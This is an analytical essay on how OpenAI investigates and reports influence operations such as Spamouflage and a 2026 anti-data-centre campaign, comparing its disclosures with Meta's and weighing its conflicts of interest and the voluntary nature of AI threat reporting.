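OpenAI based its findings about Spamouflage on records that only it holds, so readers have to take most of the findings on trust. How reasonable that trust is depends on how the company investigates, how much it publishes and what it stands to gain.

### From suspicious account to published report

OpenAI's investigators look for accounts that break its usage policies, which forbid, for instance, attributing content to invented authors or impersonating real people without their consent. In its Spamouflage case study, OpenAI does not explain what first drew attention to the network's accounts. It may have left this out because operators can read these reports too.

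Prompts alone are often not enough to tell whether a request is abusive. In October 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that a meaningful share of the abuse it looks for falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Nearly all the requests from Spamouflage's operators were of this kind.

OpenAI's investigators match an account's output to public posts, as they did with Spamouflage, and the profile that published a post may lead them to other profiles. According to OpenAI's May 2024 announcement, AI tools the company built for this work cut the investigations from weeks or months to days. But the method works only when there is public material to match, and OpenAI acknowledges in the announcement that it does not always know how people distribute what its models write.

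When OpenAI identifies an operation, it bans the accounts, tells its own safety teams what it has learned, and sends other companies indicators, which are checkable traces of the operation such as web domains or account names. It then publishes a report with a smaller selection of these indicators. Sharing them privately is probably more useful against an active network than publishing them, because a platform can check a list of accounts against its own records and remove any matches. But OpenAI did not name the companies that received its Spamouflage indicators or describe what they did with them.

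### What outsiders received

OpenAI published one Spamouflage domain (revealscum[.]com), three screenshots and a few pages of description. It said it banned a "small number of accounts" but gave no figure, and it did not publish the prompts, a list of the social media accounts, or a total for the posts and articles the operators generated. OpenAI notes in the full report that the domains in its case studies are not an exhaustive list.

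An outside researcher could use this material to examine the website and search for the thread attacking Cai Xia, but not to check OpenAI's estimate that AI produced only a minority of the network's output. Checking that estimate would require the generated texts and the full set of accounts. The finding that almost nobody engaged with the posts is hard to check for the same reason.

Meta had published much more about the same network nine months earlier. An appendix in *Second Quarter Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 200 web addresses of Spamouflage accounts and posts, which it describes as a small sample. They include 35 accounts on X, about 50 on Medium, and others on sites such as Quora, Tumblr and a fan-fiction archive. One address is on ameblo.jp, where OpenAI later found some of the articles about Fukushima.

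The detail in company threat reports lets readers connect findings from different companies. Meta's appendix records that a Spamouflage account on Quora answered a question about losing belly fat with an article on how Chinese police were strengthening international law enforcement cooperation. OpenAI listed praise for that cooperation among the themes of the material its models had written. Together, the reports show that the operators were using a new tool to promote a subject the network had already covered.

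Meta was not completely open either. It published only totals for Facebook and Instagram, and the individual addresses it listed were all on other companies' services. In *Threat Research Indicators*, a public collection of files that it was still adding to in the second half of 2026, Meta says it does not usually disclose its exact methods. It also warns that sharing an operation's links is not enough alone to tie an account to the operation. An ordinary user might have shared an article because they believed it.

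The files have had some practical use. When OpenAI investigated the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, it cited Meta's 2023 Spamouflage file to show that the network had also used Pixiv and Blogspot. OpenAI's own single indicator, revealscum[.]com, also proved useful when a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described the site. OpenAI would have recognised the site anyway, but publishing the address let readers see that the company had connected it to Spamouflage well before this user's claims came to light.

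### The case for publishing

Nine days after OpenAI's report, MIT Technology Review published *Propagandists are using AI too*, by two researchers who study online propaganda. Goldstein and DiResta (2024) argued that reporting on influence operations, alongside data sharing, should become the norm across the industry. Outsiders often cannot tell that a propagandist has used AI, let alone which company's model it was, so governments considering regulation depend partly on what the companies disclose.

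Goldstein and DiResta also wanted the public to "rightsize" the threat. CSET's *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024) highlights this phrase. CSET is the Georgetown University centre where Goldstein worked. If people hear about every fake account but not how few real users it reached, they may suspect that every post comes from a troll and lose faith in elections. Goldstein and DiResta thought OpenAI had taken this danger seriously by displaying its assessment of impact so prominently. They also did not want companies to dismiss the threat, since an operation that nobody stops can keep building an audience.

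A company's description of an operation gives outsiders limited information. Goldstein and DiResta did not think the public should simply trust what powerful companies say. They wanted OpenAI to give researchers access to more of the underlying material, as Twitter and Meta had done.

Graphika found Spamouflage by following up on another operation's accounts, which Twitter had made public. The one domain and three screenshots in OpenAI's report give researchers far fewer leads.

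OpenAI had some reason to be cautious about publishing the prompts and posts. The prompts could teach operators what to avoid, and the posts contain abuse of real people. Giving vetted researchers private access would solve much of this problem and let outsiders test the company's conclusions.

### What a refusal or a ban achieves

Even a fully open company can report only what happens on its own service. In the Takaichi campaign, for example, OpenAI saw the plan and later saw evidence that the operators had carried it out elsewhere.

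In mid-October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and would soon become Japan's first female prime minister. The plan included negative comments about her and complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. The user also wanted to stir up anger about American tariffs to draw attention away from Japan's relations with China. ChatGPT refused to help, and the user paused.

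At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what OpenAI judged to be clearly the same campaign. The report's five topics closely followed the draft plan but omitted Inner Mongolia. It mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which investigators then found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot next to memes mocking Takaichi. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account had uploaded five cartoons, four of which the site listed as AI-generated.

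The user's reports also described running DeepSeek and Qwen locally. These are Chinese open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, where the developer cannot read the prompts or ban the user. OpenAI did not identify which model, if any, the operators had used in place of ChatGPT for the Takaichi campaign.

The refusal therefore seems to have denied the operators one source of advice without stopping the campaign. It might have made their work slightly worse. The first version of their hashtag was in awkward Japanese. A more idiomatic version appeared in November, but a colleague who spoke good Japanese could have corrected the wording as well as ChatGPT.

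A ban similarly takes away a convenient tool and forces the operators to find another. For an organisation with hundreds of staff and its own locally run models, that is probably a minor nuisance. A ban also makes it harder for investigators to follow what the user does next. OpenAI only learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead because the user was still able to return with a status report. But keeping such an account open to gather evidence risks helping the operation, so there is no obviously correct time to close it.

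According to *AI propaganda factories*, in the newsletter TechLetters, serious operators will avoid hosted services like ChatGPT because a company can detect and shut down their accounts, which wastes their resources. A company can't do this if they run a model locally. On this view, periodic threat reports will mostly miss what serious operators do.

That is plausible for a disciplined operation, but many operators are undisciplined. In June 2026 OpenAI described two more groups of users, probably in China, who wrote posts with ChatGPT even though they needed VPNs (services that hide a user's location) to reach it and had Chinese models available. OpenAI could not determine why they used ChatGPT. The law enforcement user, whose colleagues supposedly had local models, still used ChatGPT to edit sensitive paperwork.

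Threat reports are good evidence that certain kinds of abuse happen, but poor evidence of how much happens in total. If OpenAI found fewer Chinese operations next year, the operators might have given up, or they might have moved to a model that nobody monitors. OpenAI conceded something similar in its June 2025 report, which describes AI as only one part of a wider system and OpenAI as only one part of that.

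Other companies can fill some of the gap. Whichever model writes a post, the operators still have to publish it somewhere, and the platform can see the account they use. Rosen, then Meta's chief information security officer, argued in 2023 that openness across the industry leads to further takedowns, stronger products and sometimes government sanctions. Meta had publicly attributed the Russian operation Doppelganger to two firms in 2022, and the European Union sanctioned both the following July. Exposure may have made the operators' work harder, but it didn't end it. They were using OpenAI's models in 2024, and Meta was still publishing new research on them in the second half of 2026.

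### OpenAI's stake in its findings

OpenAI also decides which operations to make public, and some of its findings serve its interests. In May 2024, it clearly stood to benefit from concluding that its models had not helped propagandists reach more people. This is a minor concern for Spamouflage, because independent researchers had also found that the network lacked an audience. The problem is more acute in the report of 10 June 2026.

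That report described a campaign that OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to produce comments and comic strips claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They posted these on X with links to genuine news stories about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power companies to have supply available. OpenAI thought the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. A second campaign criticised American tariffs, and accounts connected to it falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

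OpenAI did not attribute either campaign to Spamouflage. It mentioned the network only for comparison, because in 2022 Spamouflage accounts had attacked Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian company planning a processing plant in Texas.

Neither campaign seems to have found an audience, and OpenAI reported "no evidence of meaningful breakout" for the data-centre posts. It argued that the campaigns were significant for what they revealed about the operators' intentions.

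OpenAI needs data centres and had been seeking money to build them in the United States. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT* observed that the company was not a neutral party, but noted that OpenAI had not blamed foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to data centres. The introduction to OpenAI's report reads partly as advocacy, since it calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership".

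OpenAI also published the report during a political argument about foreign campaigns against American AI development. Earlier that month, Republican members of Congress had asked the Trump administration to investigate such campaigns, citing work by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and by Power the Future, an energy industry advocacy group. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected OpenAI's findings to fuel claims about these campaigns before the midterm elections. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded by accusing the Party of exploiting American openness to divide the country. He also said there were "legitimate questions about data centres", according to IANS's *China using ChatGPT to target US AI debate* (2026).

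Several journalists were sceptical. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the findings a "convenient narrative" for developers facing local opposition, and warned that fear of foreign manipulation could obscure communities' real concerns about energy. The article also called the operators hackers, although OpenAI had not accused them of hacking. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) added that the campaign "used facts that happen to be true". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the report echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry.

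Ben Nimmo, who wrote the report, told CyberScoop that the debate existed before the influence operation and that OpenAI had seen no sign that the Chinese operators had influenced it. He called the views on both sides reasonable but objected to foreigners posing as Americans to shape them.

OpenAI reported that almost nobody saw the posts, which is a good answer to the charge that it exaggerated. A company trying to discredit its opponents would have had little reason to report this. The comments included true facts, but the accounts were still deceptive because they misrepresented who was speaking.

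OpenAI's February 2026 report covered seven cases, from romance scams to Russian propaganda, but the June report covered only two obscure campaigns that touched the company's own business. Readers cannot see what else OpenAI found in the same months and left out, so they cannot tell whether these campaigns were unusually important or just unusually relevant to OpenAI. Nimmo also cannot control how politicians use his work. Someone who wants to dismiss local opposition as Chinese propaganda can cite the campaign without mentioning its reach.

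### Who has to report

Many AI companies publish nothing comparable. In December 2025, the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, reviewed 30 AI companies in the United States and China. Its report, *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025), found that 60% of the American firms and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information about new risks. The review counted only publicly available information about risks involving a company's products, services or consumers.

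That criterion covers much more than influence operations, so a firm could meet it without exposing a propaganda network. The review is also part of a project that advocates an American-led victory in the AI race and so has an interest in a comparison that flatters American companies. Still, the gap between 60% and zero is hard to explain by framing alone. Anthropic is one American company that publishes regularly. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic's reports of March and August 2025, which describe real attempts to misuse its Claude models and how the company responded.

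All this reporting is voluntary. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes information sharing, in which companies and others continually exchange what they know, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specified event, usually because a law requires it. The Forum worries that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report.

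A public threat report fits neither definition neatly, because it is voluntary but goes to everyone, and nobody has to offer anything in return. In March 2025, the Forum's six members, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to the models themselves, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. That list does not include influence operations, so OpenAI presumably exchanges information about networks like Spamouflage under other arrangements.

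No American or European law appears to require an AI company to tell the public about an influence operation. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, singles out California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that bear on frontier developers. Both laws focus on catastrophic harm, and a dozen fake accounts insulting a dissident would almost certainly fall below their thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public.

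China's rules are stricter in one respect. Since August 2023, China has required companies offering generative AI services there to stop any illegal content or misuse they detect and report it to the authorities, according to a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) says such requirements give Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some measures. These requirements would help little against Spamouflage, because the company would be reporting the operation to a government whose police were probably running part of it. If the operators had downloaded the model, the company would have no record of their prompts to report.
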